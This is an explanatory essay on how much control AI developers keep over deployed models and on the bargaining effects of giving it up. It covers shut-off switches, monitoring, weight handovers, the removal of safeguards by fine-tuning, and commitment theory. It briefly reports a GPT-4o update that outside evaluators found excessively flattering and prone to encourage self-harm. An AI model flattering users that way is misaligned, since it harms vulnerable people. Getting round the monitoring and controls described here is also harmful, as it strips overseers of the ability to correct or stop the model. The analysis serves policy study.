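# Giving up control of deployed AI systems: what it does to a developer's bargaining position

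## What control does a developer keep after it delivers an AI system, and how can it give that up?

Post-deployment control is a developer's power to switch off, monitor or change an AI system once customers are using it. Most developers keep a great deal of this control because most customers never receive the system and instead send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs. But some customers, including armies and weapons laboratories, want the system on their own machines, and some developers publish their systems for anyone to copy. The developer can then lose the ability to switch off, monitor or change a system that is in daily use.

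A developer gives up control of a delivered AI system by removing its own power over the system, which goes further than promising not to use that power. It is not obvious whether this helps or hurts the developer in dealings with large customers and states. A supplier that cannot switch off its product can no longer threaten to do so, but it may also have removed the customer's best reason for going elsewhere. The question reached the courts in 2026, after the US Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the ground that Anthropic might disable its models during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the company had no technical means of doing so.

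### Weights, and why a delivered model stays fixed

A trained model is a file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, define how the model behaves, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* explains. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Running the model afterwards doesn't change the weights, and anyone who has the file and powerful enough computers can run it without asking the developer.

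A delivered model does not change on its own, and nobody can fix it with a small patch as they could a word processor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence, which the government had not rebutted, that updating one of Anthropic's Claude models means training a new model to replace the old one. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, does alter an existing model's weights, and anyone who has the weights file can do it. But this produces a new file, which somebody still has to install in place of the old one.

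The safety stack, which is easier to change, consists of the filters, classifiers (small models that label text as harmful or harmless) and monitoring tools that run alongside a model. A developer can revise these every day without changing the weights, but only if it runs them itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who has the model on a private machine can leave them out.

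### Six things a developer may hold

Shut-off power is the technical ability to stop a delivered system from working or to withdraw access to it. Monitoring is the technical ability to see how the customer uses it. Update power is control over changes to the system and over which new versions the customer receives. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, used this kind of control. In April 2025 it updated its model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because the model ran on its own service.

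Built-in behaviour, such as a trained refusal to help with certain requests, is a power only in a loose sense. It travels with the weights and operates without the developer's involvement. The developer chooses it before delivery and can revise it afterwards only by replacing the model. How long it lasts depends on who else can train the model. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make the work more onerous. Keeping knowledge out of a model seems to last better than training it to refuse. In the research they review, leaving whole fields of science out of the training data produced more durable safeguards than filtering the data to shape a model's propensities, although one test of such filtering on an OpenAI model found it ineffective.

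A use restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses, whether or not the developer can detect or stop them. Its value depends on someone noticing a breach and on the developer being able to enforce the term through a court or a commercial threat.

The remaining form of control is over the supply of the next version. Strictly, this is part of update power, but it needs its own entry because it remains after the rest are gone. A developer that cannot access or change any delivered copy can still refuse to sell the customer a successor.

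### The forms of delivery

A developer that provides access through its own servers keeps all six kinds of control. It can check who its customers are, look for misuse, and cut off those who break the rules, so it has a way to enforce use restrictions. GPT-4o in 2025 is an example.

In a second form, the model runs in a cloud that the customer uses, with the developer's safety stack around it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind, in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack. The company that owns the cloud may hold some of the controls, and the split between it and the developer can change. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Developers generally cannot enter the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output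 data with model providers*. Anthropic departed from this in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. Customers had to agree to share their prompts and the model's outputs before they could use it, and Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, according to the AWS launch notice. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had no other setting to choose, whereas data from every earlier Claude model on Bedrock had stayed with Amazon.

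By August 2026, the documentation on AWS's European site described a different arrangement. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, its own staff may review what the classifiers flag, and the developer receives none of the traffic. This may be a change of policy or a difference between regions. Either way, customers have used the same weights both with the developer monitoring and with only the host monitoring.

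A developer can keep the power to shut off an AI system even when the customer has the hardware, the electricity and the data. Google keeps this power over a version of its Gemini models that runs in the customer's own building, on a server the customer buys. The model runs inside a sealed software environment, and repeated checks over the internet confirm that nobody has tampered with the seal. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the system shuts down until the connection returns, according to Google Cloud's documentation.

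An air-gapped installation, one with no connection to outside networks, removes that link. Google offers this too. Sambi (2026), the Google vice president responsible for the product line, describes it as fully disconnected, and Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* confirms that it needs no connection to the company's cloud. The developer can no longer observe the system, but the customer still does not get the weights. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that on one such server even the owner of the hardware cannot extract or inspect them, and that loading a new version requires a brief private connection to Google.

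Classified installations are often similar. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works on American nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its supercomputer Venado, on a classified network. An OpenAI representative had brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases, with armed security (Keating, 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). OpenAI physically handed over the weights, but the public announcement leaves open whether the laboratory may copy and retrain them, which a fuller handover would require.

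When a developer hands weights to one customer on ordinary commercial terms, contract rights take the place of technical ones. The French company Mistral AI won a framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry in January 2026, under which its models will run on the state's own infrastructure, as Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reported. The ministry may have negotiated terms of its own. The standard ones, which Mistral AI (2026) put into effect in March, give a fair idea of what a developer asks for when it cannot look inside:

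- Where the subscription has a usage limit, the customer counts its own use and reports it every quarter.
- Mistral may audit the customer once a year, at ten business days' notice, and keeps this right for a year after the agreement ends.
- If an audit turns up unauthorised copies, Mistral may demand their destruction.
- The customer must report any suspected leak of the weights immediately.

Mistral's general usage policy does not cover products that run on a customer's infrastructure, according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. However, Mistral's March terms require customers to follow that policy when they use its audio models, which can clone voices.

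Open weights are weights published for anyone to download. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models this way in 2025, under a permissive licence and a short usage policy that, according to OpenAI, let people run, modify and redistribute them. The larger model had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* states that if someone trains the refusals away after release, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, likewise treats release as irreversible. The original file keeps its built-in behaviour, but anyone can also download thousands of altered versions of open models with the safeguards removed.

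| Form of delivery | Shut-off power | Monitoring | Update power | Built-in behaviour | Use restrictions | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers (GPT-4o) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the developer can revise it | Yes, with access as the sanction | Yes |
| Cloud with the developer's safety stack (OpenAI and the Department of War) | Yes, perhaps shared with the host | Depends on the terms | Yes, over the safety stack at least | Yes | Yes | Yes |
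| Customer's premises with a live link (connected Gemini) | Yes, after 30 minutes offline | Of the software's integrity | Yes, through the link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classified or air-gapped (o3 at Los Alamos, air-gapped Gemini) | No remote switch | No | Only when the customer lets a new version in | Yes, unless the customer can retrain the model | On paper | Yes |
| Weights handed to one customer (Mistral AI's standard terms) | No | Reports and audits only | No | Until the customer retrains the model | On paper | Yes |
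| Open weights (gpt-oss) | No | No | No | Until anyone retrains a copy | On paper, against unknown users | Yes |

### Being unable and promising not to

Suppose Google promised a customer in writing that it would never shut down the connected version of Gemini. Google could still do so by breaking the promise and paying damages, or a government could order it to. A severed cable would also stop the machine after half an hour, even if Google wanted it to keep running. The air-gapped version has no such link, so the customer need not rely on Google's good faith on this point.

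A developer can also have a right that it cannot enforce by itself. Mistral has the right to demand that a customer destroy unauthorised copies, but it cannot delete them. Such a right depends on what a court will enforce, and if the customer is a state, the court may be one of that state's own.

A developer's inability to do something may not extend to other companies or to later versions of its model. On the usual Bedrock terms, a developer cannot see what customers type, but Amazon might be able to because it runs the machines. Anthropic could not see how Bedrock customers used its earlier models, and it did not need to reopen those arrangements to gain that visibility. It made visibility a condition of using Fable 5, and customers could decide whether they wanted the better model enough to accept. A developer that still controls the next version can therefore ask for the return of powers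 it gave up over the last one.

Giving up a power also differs from never having built it. OpenAI alone held the gpt-oss weights until it published them. A company that sells into a classified network, as Anthropic did with the Claude Gov models it made for national security agencies, may never have had access to the deployed system. The technical result is much the same in both cases, but the bargaining may differ. A customer whose own security rules would have kept the developer out anyway has little reason to give anything in return for the lack of a switch. A developer that never built a switch also has to convince the customer that none exists.

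### Disagreement payoffs

Economists measure the strength of a party's bargaining position by its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. Suppose a developer and a customer can create a surplus of 100 by making a deal, and each gets 0 otherwise. If they split the surplus equally, each gets 50. If the developer could instead get 20 from another buyer, it would not accept less than 20 from this customer. Splitting the remaining 80 equally would then give the developer 60 in total and the customer 40.

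In general, if the surplus is S and the disagreement payoffs are d₁ for the developer and d₂ for the customer, the developer receives

d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2.

For a given surplus, each party's share depends only on the difference between the two sides' payoffs without a deal. A party gains 10 by raising its own no-deal payoff by 20 or by lowering the other side's by 20. If both payoffs rise by 20, each party still gets 50. This assumes that the parties split the gains from a deal equally, but a more patient or more stubborn party may do better than the formula predicts.

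The power to shut off a model lowers d₂, the customer's payoff if talks fail. If a customer's contract is up for renewal and the developer can switch off the old model, failed talks leave the customer with nothing, so the developer gets 50 from a deal. If the customer holds a copy that keeps running and is worth 20 without a new contract, the developer gets 40. The old copy's value depends largely on the next version, because a fixed model keeps working but falls behind newer ones. For example, Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, and by August the AWS documentation already listed Fable 5.1. If the old copy is worth only 4, the developer's share rises to 48.

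This analysis assumes the surplus stays at 100. A customer might value a system more because nobody else can switch it off, which would increase the surplus. If the old copy is worth 20, the surplus would have to reach 120 for the developer to get 50 again.

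## When does tying one's own hands help in a negotiation?

A developer that gives up its shut-off power gets a smaller share of a fixed surplus, but losing power can sometimes help a negotiator. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) worked out when this happens.

Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Yale, wrote about the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would sell it for much less. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. If one of them insists on a price, the other knows the first would accept a worse one rather than lose the deal, so nothing in the situation determines the price.

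A house buyer can announce that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. In Schelling's example, the buyer makes the claim credible by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

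The bet is a commitment, meaning a visible, hard-to-reverse step that removes some of one's own later choices in order to change what others do. Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident after the other party no longer could. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, for example, leaves the other driver to decide whether they crash.

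### What a commitment needs

Schelling saw a weakness in the buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, warning that he will otherwise sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A commitment made by contract often just moves the negotiation to someone else. If a developer promises a customer in writing never to monitor it, a state can pressure the customer to release the developer from that promise. A developer that has no network connection to the system avoids this problem, because its inability to monitor doesn't depend on a promise that someone could waive.

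The other side must also see and understand the commitment. Otherwise, in Schelling's view, it gives up flexibility needlessly. Timing matters too, because the commitment has to come before the other side makes its own. If two people bargain by post and each mails a final offer before receiving the other's, they may commit to incompatible prices and lose the sale. Similarly, a person who expects a threat has to act before the threatener commits to it, since being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help.

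Tying one's own hands helps only if it removes the concession the opponent wants. In Schelling's example, union officials stir up the members before wage talks, until the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less than $2. Management then faces negotiators who could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to. A developer that gives up monitoring can no longer hand over a customer's records. But if it keeps the power to shut the system off, a state can still order it to cut the customer off, and the lack of monitoring gives it no grounds to refuse.

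### Being unable to comply and being unable to punish

Several of Schelling's examples concern people who cannot do what a threatener would demand. A police officer with numbered, unerasable tickets writes down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. A time lock on a bank vault works similarly, as did a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing recorded grades.

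Someone who makes threats needs the power to carry them out, and none of these people gave up a weapon. Carrying out a threat would usually hurt both sides, so the opponent may not believe it. The person making the threat can solve this by making the punishment hard to withhold. In another of Schelling's examples, a person visibly carries explosives that any attack would set off, which deters attackers better than if he kept control of them. The equivalent for a developer would be a system that stops automatically when a customer breaks the terms. A developer that instead removes its own ability to shut the system off gives up the threat.

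A developer can use the power to shut off a deployed system to threaten the customer, but a foreign government that wants the customer cut off can also demand that the developer use it. Giving up this power removes the threat against the customer and may protect the developer from the government's demand. When the state is itself the customer, the power to update the model matters more, because a ministry that dislikes the model's refusals will want the developer to train them away but has little reason to ask for its own system to be shut off. Giving up a threat can still attract a customer who fears hold-up (a demand for better terms once the customer has made an investment it cannot take elsewhere), but that gain comes from the customer's confidence rather than from any ability to resist demands.

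### A state makes a demand

A numerical example shows how narrow the protection is. Suppose a state tells a developer to use one of the developer's powers over a delivered system. If the developer complies, it loses 40 and the state gains 60. If it refuses, the state can impose a penalty that makes the developer lose 100 and the state lose 10. The state chooses whether to threaten the penalty, and it carries out any threat it makes.

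A developer that can comply with the state's demand will do so, because it loses 40 by complying and 100 by taking the penalty. If it had given up that ability beforehand and had to spend 80 to rebuild it, it would lose 120 by complying, so it would take the penalty instead. A state that knows this expects to lose 10 by making a threat, so it doesn't make one.

If rebuilding costs only 30, compliance costs 70, so the developer rebuilds, complies and ends up worse off than if it had kept the ability. A low rebuilding cost is realistic for a developer that controls the next version, as Anthropic's data-sharing condition for Claude Fable 5 showed.

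The state may also want to make an example of the developer to influence other companies. Suppose this is worth 25 to the state. Punishing the developer then leaves the state 15 better off even though the developer never complies, and the developer loses the full 100.

| The developer's position | Cost of complying | What happens | Developer loses | State gains |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Able to comply | 40 | The developer complies | 40 | 60 |
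| Unable; rebuilding costs 30 | 70 | The developer rebuilds and complies | 70 | 60 |
| Unable; rebuilding costs 80 | 120 | The state makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Unable; rebuilding costs 80 and the example is worth 25 | 120 | The developer refuses and the state punishes | 100 | 15 |

In general, let c be the cost of the act, r the cost of rebuilding, p the penalty, k what punishment costs the state and e what the example is worth to it. There are three regimes for a developer that has given up the ability:

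- If c + r < p, it complies anyway and loses c + r, which is r more than before.
- If c + r > p and e < k, the state leaves it alone and it loses nothing.
- If c + r > p and e > k, the state punishes it and it loses p.

A developer may not know how much the state values making an example of it. If rebuilding costs 80, a developer that gives up control loses 100 if the state punishes it anyway and nothing if the state doesn't. A developer that keeps control loses 40 for certain. Giving up control therefore lowers its expected loss only if the chance of punishment is below 40%.

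The state may also be able to raise the penalty. If it could credibly threaten 130, the developer would spend the 80 on rebuilding and then comply, at a total cost of 120. The state doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, and Schelling observed that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. Giving up control therefore protects the developer only if the largest penalty the state could credibly threaten is below 120. If the state can credibly threaten more than that, the developer loses 120 instead of the 40 it would have lost by complying with control intact.

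Giving up control can also lose a developer a profitable sale. The act is worth 60 to the state and costs a developer that has kept control 40, so a state that could not threaten might buy it. At a price of 50, each side would gain 10. A developer that has given up control must first spend 30 on rebuilding, which raises its cost to 70, more than the act is worth to the state. Schelling made the same point about the secret ballot, which protects voters from coercion but hinders those who want to sell their votes.

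All this assumes that the state knows what the developer can do. Suppose instead that the state thinks there is a probability b that the developer is secretly able to comply. Leaving aside the value of making an example of the developer, the state gains 60 by threatening if the developer is able and loses 10 if not. Threatening is worthwhile when 60b > 10(1 − b), that is, when b is more than one in seven. The developer therefore has to make the state about 86% sure of its inability. If the state is only 80% sure, it threatens, and the developer can't comply without unacceptable harm, so it loses 100 and ends up worse off than if it had kept the power.

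### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

Doubt might do more damage than that calculation suggests. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second party sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game in which one player either commits or doesn't, and the other then yields or resists. (These labels are for clarity; the participants saw only "left" and "right".) The payoffs were in German marks.

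| | Second player yields | Second player resists |
|---|---|---|
| First player commits | 4.80 and 2.40 | 1.60 and 0.80 |
| First player doesn't commit | 6.40 and 3.20 | 3.20 and 4.80 |

If the second player can see without error whether the first has committed, he yields to a commitment and resists otherwise, so the first player commits and earns 4.80. The result changes if the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. If the second player is certain that the first has committed, he will treat any contrary signal as an error and yield anyway. But then the first player could earn 6.40 by not committing, so certain commitment is unstable. If each player must settle on one definite action, the only stable outcome is that the first player doesn't commit and the second resists, which gives the first player 3.20.

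Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, argue that Bagwell's result depends on restricting the players to definite actions. If they can randomise, his game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the first player commits 99% of the time. The second player always yields when the signal indicates commitment, and yields about half the time when it indicates no commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that in almost all games of this type, at least one of the noise-free outcomes survives small noise.

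A similar problem arises when the second player must pay to observe the first move. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard games a small observation cost leads to the same outcome as if the move were unobservable, although committing regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) let the second player choose how precise a signal to buy and found an equilibrium in which committing keeps its full value. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether observation costs remove the value of committing, because much depends on which equilibrium people play.

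Huck and Müller's experiment supports commitment, though fewer first players committed when the signal second players received was noisier. They put 40 students in each of three groups, with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise, and had each student play five rounds against different opponents. With 1% noise, the number of first players who committed rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 of 20 to 14. In a further ten-round session with 10% noise, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Second players mostly believed the signal, and resisted in only 16 of the 212 cases in which it indicated a commitment.

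People learned to trust a slightly unreliable signal, but only after several rounds with full feedback. A developer negotiating with a state over a new kind of system is closer to the first round, when 10% noise deterred most players from committing. The experiment also doesn't refute a practical implication of Bagwell's logic. If a state were so sure the developer had removed its own access that it stopped checking, the developer would have a reason to keep a hidden way in, so a state that plans to rely on the developer's lack of access has to keep inspecting.

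### Commitments that a party can undo at a price

Most commitments are partly reversible. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) models two sides dividing a cake. Each side first announces the share it wants, then incurs a penalty if it accepts less. A side's final share is larger when its penalty for each additional unit it concedes is higher.

Suppose, for example, that each side suffers a penalty for retreating from its announced share, at rates of k₁ and k₂ per unit. Giving up a unit of cake then lowers the first side's payoff by 1 + k₁, and the two sides split the cake in the ratio (1 + k₁) to (1 + k₂). If the second side's rate is zero, the first gets 60% of the cake when its own rate is 0.5 and two thirds when it is 1. Neither side suffers a penalty in equilibrium, because the announced shares add up to the whole cake.

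In Muthoo's model, even a modest cost of backing down helps a bargainer, whereas in the compliance game a rebuilding cost of 30 only added to the developer's loss. The results differ because Muthoo's bargainers can divide the stakes in any proportion, and the split depends on how costly it is for each side to concede, while the state in the compliance game makes an all-or-nothing demand and pays no compensation. A partly reversible loss of control should therefore help a developer more in negotiating price or contract terms than in resisting a state order.

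### When both sides commit

States can also tie their own hands, often more easily than companies can. Schelling pointed out that an American negotiator's position is firmer when Congress has fixed it by law and will not meet again in time to change it. Suppose a developer has irreversibly given up the power to update a system, and a legislature has barred the ministry from buying any system that its supplier cannot modify. The developer and the ministry then cannot make a deal, even though both might prefer one.

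Vincent Crawford formally modeled this danger in 1982, and Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, rebuilt the model in a slightly simpler form. Two sides each demand a share of a pie before they know how much they would lose by backing down. This loss is either zero or more than the whole pie, and the probability of the large loss is q. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its own loss and decides whether to stand firm. A side facing the large loss always stands firm, so when both face it, which happens with probability q², they get nothing. For any value of q there is an equilibrium with this risk, and if q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

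Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen explained in 2008 why sensible bargainers would risk deadlock. In their model, each attempt to commit succeeds or fails by chance. Suppose the surplus is 100 and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. If only one side commits, it gets everything; if neither does, they split equally; if both do, the surplus is lost. When my opponent tries for everything and succeeds, I get nothing whether or not I have tried too. When he fails, trying gives me a 30% chance of getting 100 instead of 50. My expected payoff is therefore 45.5 if I try and 35 if I hold back, so I try, and my opponent reasons the same way. Together we expect only 91, because both attempts succeed 9% of the time. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* adds that this outcome may be unavoidable if the parties can attempt commitments only before the talks begin.

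Dutta's own results are more hopeful. He let the cost of backing down take any value in a range and assumed that both sides learn the two costs almost exactly after making their demands. A greedier demand then makes the opponent less likely to concede, which discourages greed. Impasse disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough.

In the laboratory, people who can commit demand less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 people in Jena divide 12 euros over 16 rounds. One person proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it; after a rejection, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In some sessions, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum. In theory, she should demand 10 euros and get it. The average demand was about 6.4 euros, close to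 an equal split, though still well above the minimums that responders set in the game without commitments. When commitment was possible, almost every pair reached a deal in the late rounds, even if both sides could commit, while rejections continued in the game without commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the restraint mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity.

The software in this experiment enforced every commitment and showed it to both players, which is more than a developer can arrange. When a negotiator can back down, the penalty for doing so seems to matter. In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders chose both a minimum acceptable offer and the cost of abandoning it, and proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the minimum credible.

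### Bus drivers who could not open the fare box

In the compliance game, demands stop if the victim visibly cannot meet them. A change that American bus companies made in the late 1960s comes close to testing this. In Washington in 1968, after the murder of a driver, drivers refused to work at night for two weeks. They returned on June 4 under a new system, which *Crime on the Bus* describes. A passenger without the exact fare got a paper slip to redeem at the company's office, and the money went into a locked box that the driver could not open. Between June 11 and August 31 there were two bus robberies. By the end of August 1969, 34 cities had adopted exact fares and locked boxes.

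The evidence from Washington covers one city over one summer, with no control group. New York offers better evidence. In *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974) studied eight years of subway robberies there for the New York City-Rand Institute. When robberies of bus drivers jumped in 1968 and 1969, subway robberies fell below the level the researchers would otherwise have expected. When buses began requiring exact fares, robberies of bus drivers virtually ceased and subway robberies returned to the expected level.

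Chaiken and colleagues warn that crime figures follow long social trends and depend on what the police choose to record, and an expected level is only an estimate. However, the number of transit police stayed fairly constant from 1965 to 1971, so police numbers are unlikely to explain the swing. Under exact fares, drivers could no longer hand over the fares, but they also stopped carrying cash for change, so there was less to steal. This is a harder problem for the theory, because the figures do not show the two effects separately. Time-locked vaults might allow a cleaner test, but Schelling mentioned them only as an illustration and gave no robbery figures.

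The robbers apparently went elsewhere, and a state might do the same. If a developer cannot see how customers use its model but a cloud company can, the state can take its demand to the cloud company. The customer is then still at risk, even though the developer is safe.

A developer also seems likely to get less protection than the bus drivers did, because states differ from robbers. A robber gains little by hurting a driver who cannot pay, although people still attack drivers for other reasons (the Oakland bus company counted 25 physical assaults on its drivers in the first four months of 1974). A state that regulates a whole industry may gain a good deal by making an example of one company. A state can also try to make a developer rebuild what it removed, whereas no robber could order the bus companies to start giving change again.

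## Why might a customer pay more for a system its developer cannot switch off?

An army that adopts an AI model has to connect it to its own databases, rewrite procedures and train staff. Most of this work is worthless if the model stops running, so once the army has paid for it, a developer that can shut the model off can demand better terms. An army that expects this may never do the work, and the developer then loses the sale. This risk, known as hold-up, gives a developer a reason to give up its shut-off power even when no state is threatening it.

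### Control over what the contract leaves out

A contract can fix the price and forbid the developer to cut the customer off, but it cannot cover every situation that will matter, because nobody can list them all in advance. Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that the owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then finds that more would sell. The contract has no provision for a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. The two sides will probably agree to print, because both can gain, but a printer who owns the press can charge more because he can refuse.

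Grossman and Hart's argument suggests why a customer would find little comfort in a developer's promise to use its switch only in an emergency. An owner cannot commit to intervening selectively, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify beforehand. If the two sides could define every emergency, they could write the definition into the contract.

Their model has three steps. The parties first sign a contract that settles only who controls which assets and who pays whom. Each then makes investments that no contract can specify. Finally the situation becomes clear, and they renegotiate at no cost and split the gains equally. Renegotiation always leads to the best use of the assets, so in the model a developer would never actually switch anything off. The damage comes at the second step, because each investor looks ahead to the bargaining. If an investment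 benefits only the party that makes it, that party's return is

½ × (what the investment adds if talks fail) + ½ × (what it adds if they succeed).

The first term counts even though the talks never fail. Shut-off power makes it zero for a customer whose integration has no other use.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined control of an asset solely as the power to exclude others from it, which is very close to what a developer's switch does. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine whose only customer, a tycoon on a yacht, values the result at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because the skipper is easy to replace.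 He expects half, or 120, so he learns it.

### A worked example

Suppose a running AI system is worth 100 to a customer, who must first spend 60 on integration that has no other use and that no court can verify. If the developer keeps the power to shut the system off, it renegotiates after the integration and takes 50. The customer foresees a loss of 10 and doesn't integrate, so both sides get nothing. If the developer gives up that power, the customer keeps the whole 100, and the two sides can agree in advance to split the surplus of 40. The customer pays the developer 20 at the start, and each side gains 20.

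At c = 30, the customer integrates whether or not the developer keeps the switch. A developer that keeps it gets 50 and leaves the customer 20. If the developer gives it up, the two sides split the surplus of 70 equally, so the developer gets 35, or 15 less.

| Integration cost | Developer's gain with the switch | Customer's gain with the switch | Each side's gain without it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
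| 30 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving up the power to switch the system off therefore pays the developer when c is between 50 and 100. Below 50 the customer integrates despite the hold-up, and above 100 the integration isn't worth doing. Giving up the power also raises the most a customer would pay at the start, from 20 to 70 at c = 30 and from 0 to 40 at c = 60.

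The loss at c = 30 depends on the developer paying nothing in advance. A customer with equal bargaining power at the start could demand 15 as compensation for the expected hold-up, and each side would then get 35 with or without the switch. At c = 60, an advance payment would not persuade the customer to integrate, because it would keep the money either way and still lose 10 by integrating. The developer can't make the payment conditional on integration because no court can verify that work.

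The developer can take a full half afterwards only because the example also assumes that the customer has no alternative and that the developer loses nothing by switching the system off. If the customer could move its integration to a rival's model and get 40 from it, the developer could take only 30. The developer would also be limited to 30 if cutting off one customer lost it 40 in business elsewhere. In either case, the customer integrates whenever c is below 70, so giving up the switch benefits the developer only when c is between 70 and 100. A developer that has a reputation to protect and sells to customers who can easily change models therefore has little to gain from removing its switch.

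The customer must also believe that the switch is gone, and the developer must have no other hold over the system. Suppose the delivered copy keeps running, but the developer still controls new versions, and the copy is worth only 60 without them. The developer can then take 20 by bargaining over the updates. At c = 60 this does no harm, because the developer collects its 20 later instead of at the start. At c = 90 the customer expects to keep only 80, so it doesn't integrate, even though nobody can switch the system off.

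If the cloud company hosting the system can also switch it off, that company gets most of the benefit when the developer gives up its own switch. While both companies can stop the system, the customer expects a third of the total value of 100 and won't integrate at a cost of c = 40. If only the developer gives up its power, the customer expects 50 and integrates. The cloud company takes the other 50, which leaves the developer and customer a surplus of 10 to share after the cost of integration.

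### The developer also invests

In the same theory, moving control to the customer lowers the developer's incentive to invest. According to Hart and Moore, transferring ownership raises one party's incentive and lowers the other's, so control should go to the party whose investment matters more.

For instance, a developer could spend 30 on adapting its model to one customer's work, which would make the system worth 80 more to that customer. If the developer can withhold the improved version, it can bargain for 40, so it does the work. If the customer already has a right to every new version, the developer would get nothing for the improvement, so it doesn't make it, and the net gain of 50 is lost. This loss comes from giving up control over updates. A developer that gives up only the ability to switch the system off can still withhold the improved version, so it still has a reason to make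 it. The problem is also smaller for general improvements, which a developer with many customers would make anyway.

Grossman and Hart reach a similar rule. If a decision hardly affects one firm, the other should control it, because the first firm will lose little incentive to invest by giving up control. An off switch that matters greatly to a customer's operations and hardly at all to the developer's engineering should therefore go to the customer. The argument weakens if the developer cares about the switch for another reason, such as liability for what the system does.

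Hart and Moore showed that if an asset adds nothing to anyone's investment without a particular party, that party is indispensable and should own the asset. If everyone is indispensable, ownership makes no difference. So if a model were useless without its developer's constant attention, removing the switch would reassure nobody. Hart and Moore also proved that at most one party should have a veto over an asset. When the customer owns the server and the developer can stop the software, as with the connected version of Gemini, both have a veto.

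The rule against two vetoes may not apply to AI. Hart and Moore assumed that people invest in their own skills, and they noted that joint ownership may be better when two parties invest in a physical asset. A developer's investment goes mostly into the model's weights, which are more like a machine than a chef's training. A customer that controls the weights file therefore controls that investment.

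The theory also covers only the gains of the negotiating parties. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies it to AI agents that act inside a user's account on an online platform. If the platform can block these agents at will, users and the companies that make the agents invest too little in them. If users have full control, the hold-up problem shrinks, but some of the losses from security failures and privacy breaches fall on outsiders rather than on the agent's maker. As a compromise, the paper proposes that the platform be allowed to refuse access only to agents that don't meet verifiable safety requirements. Similarly, a developer and an army could both gain from removing an off switch that third parties would have wanted kept.

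### Inviting a competitor

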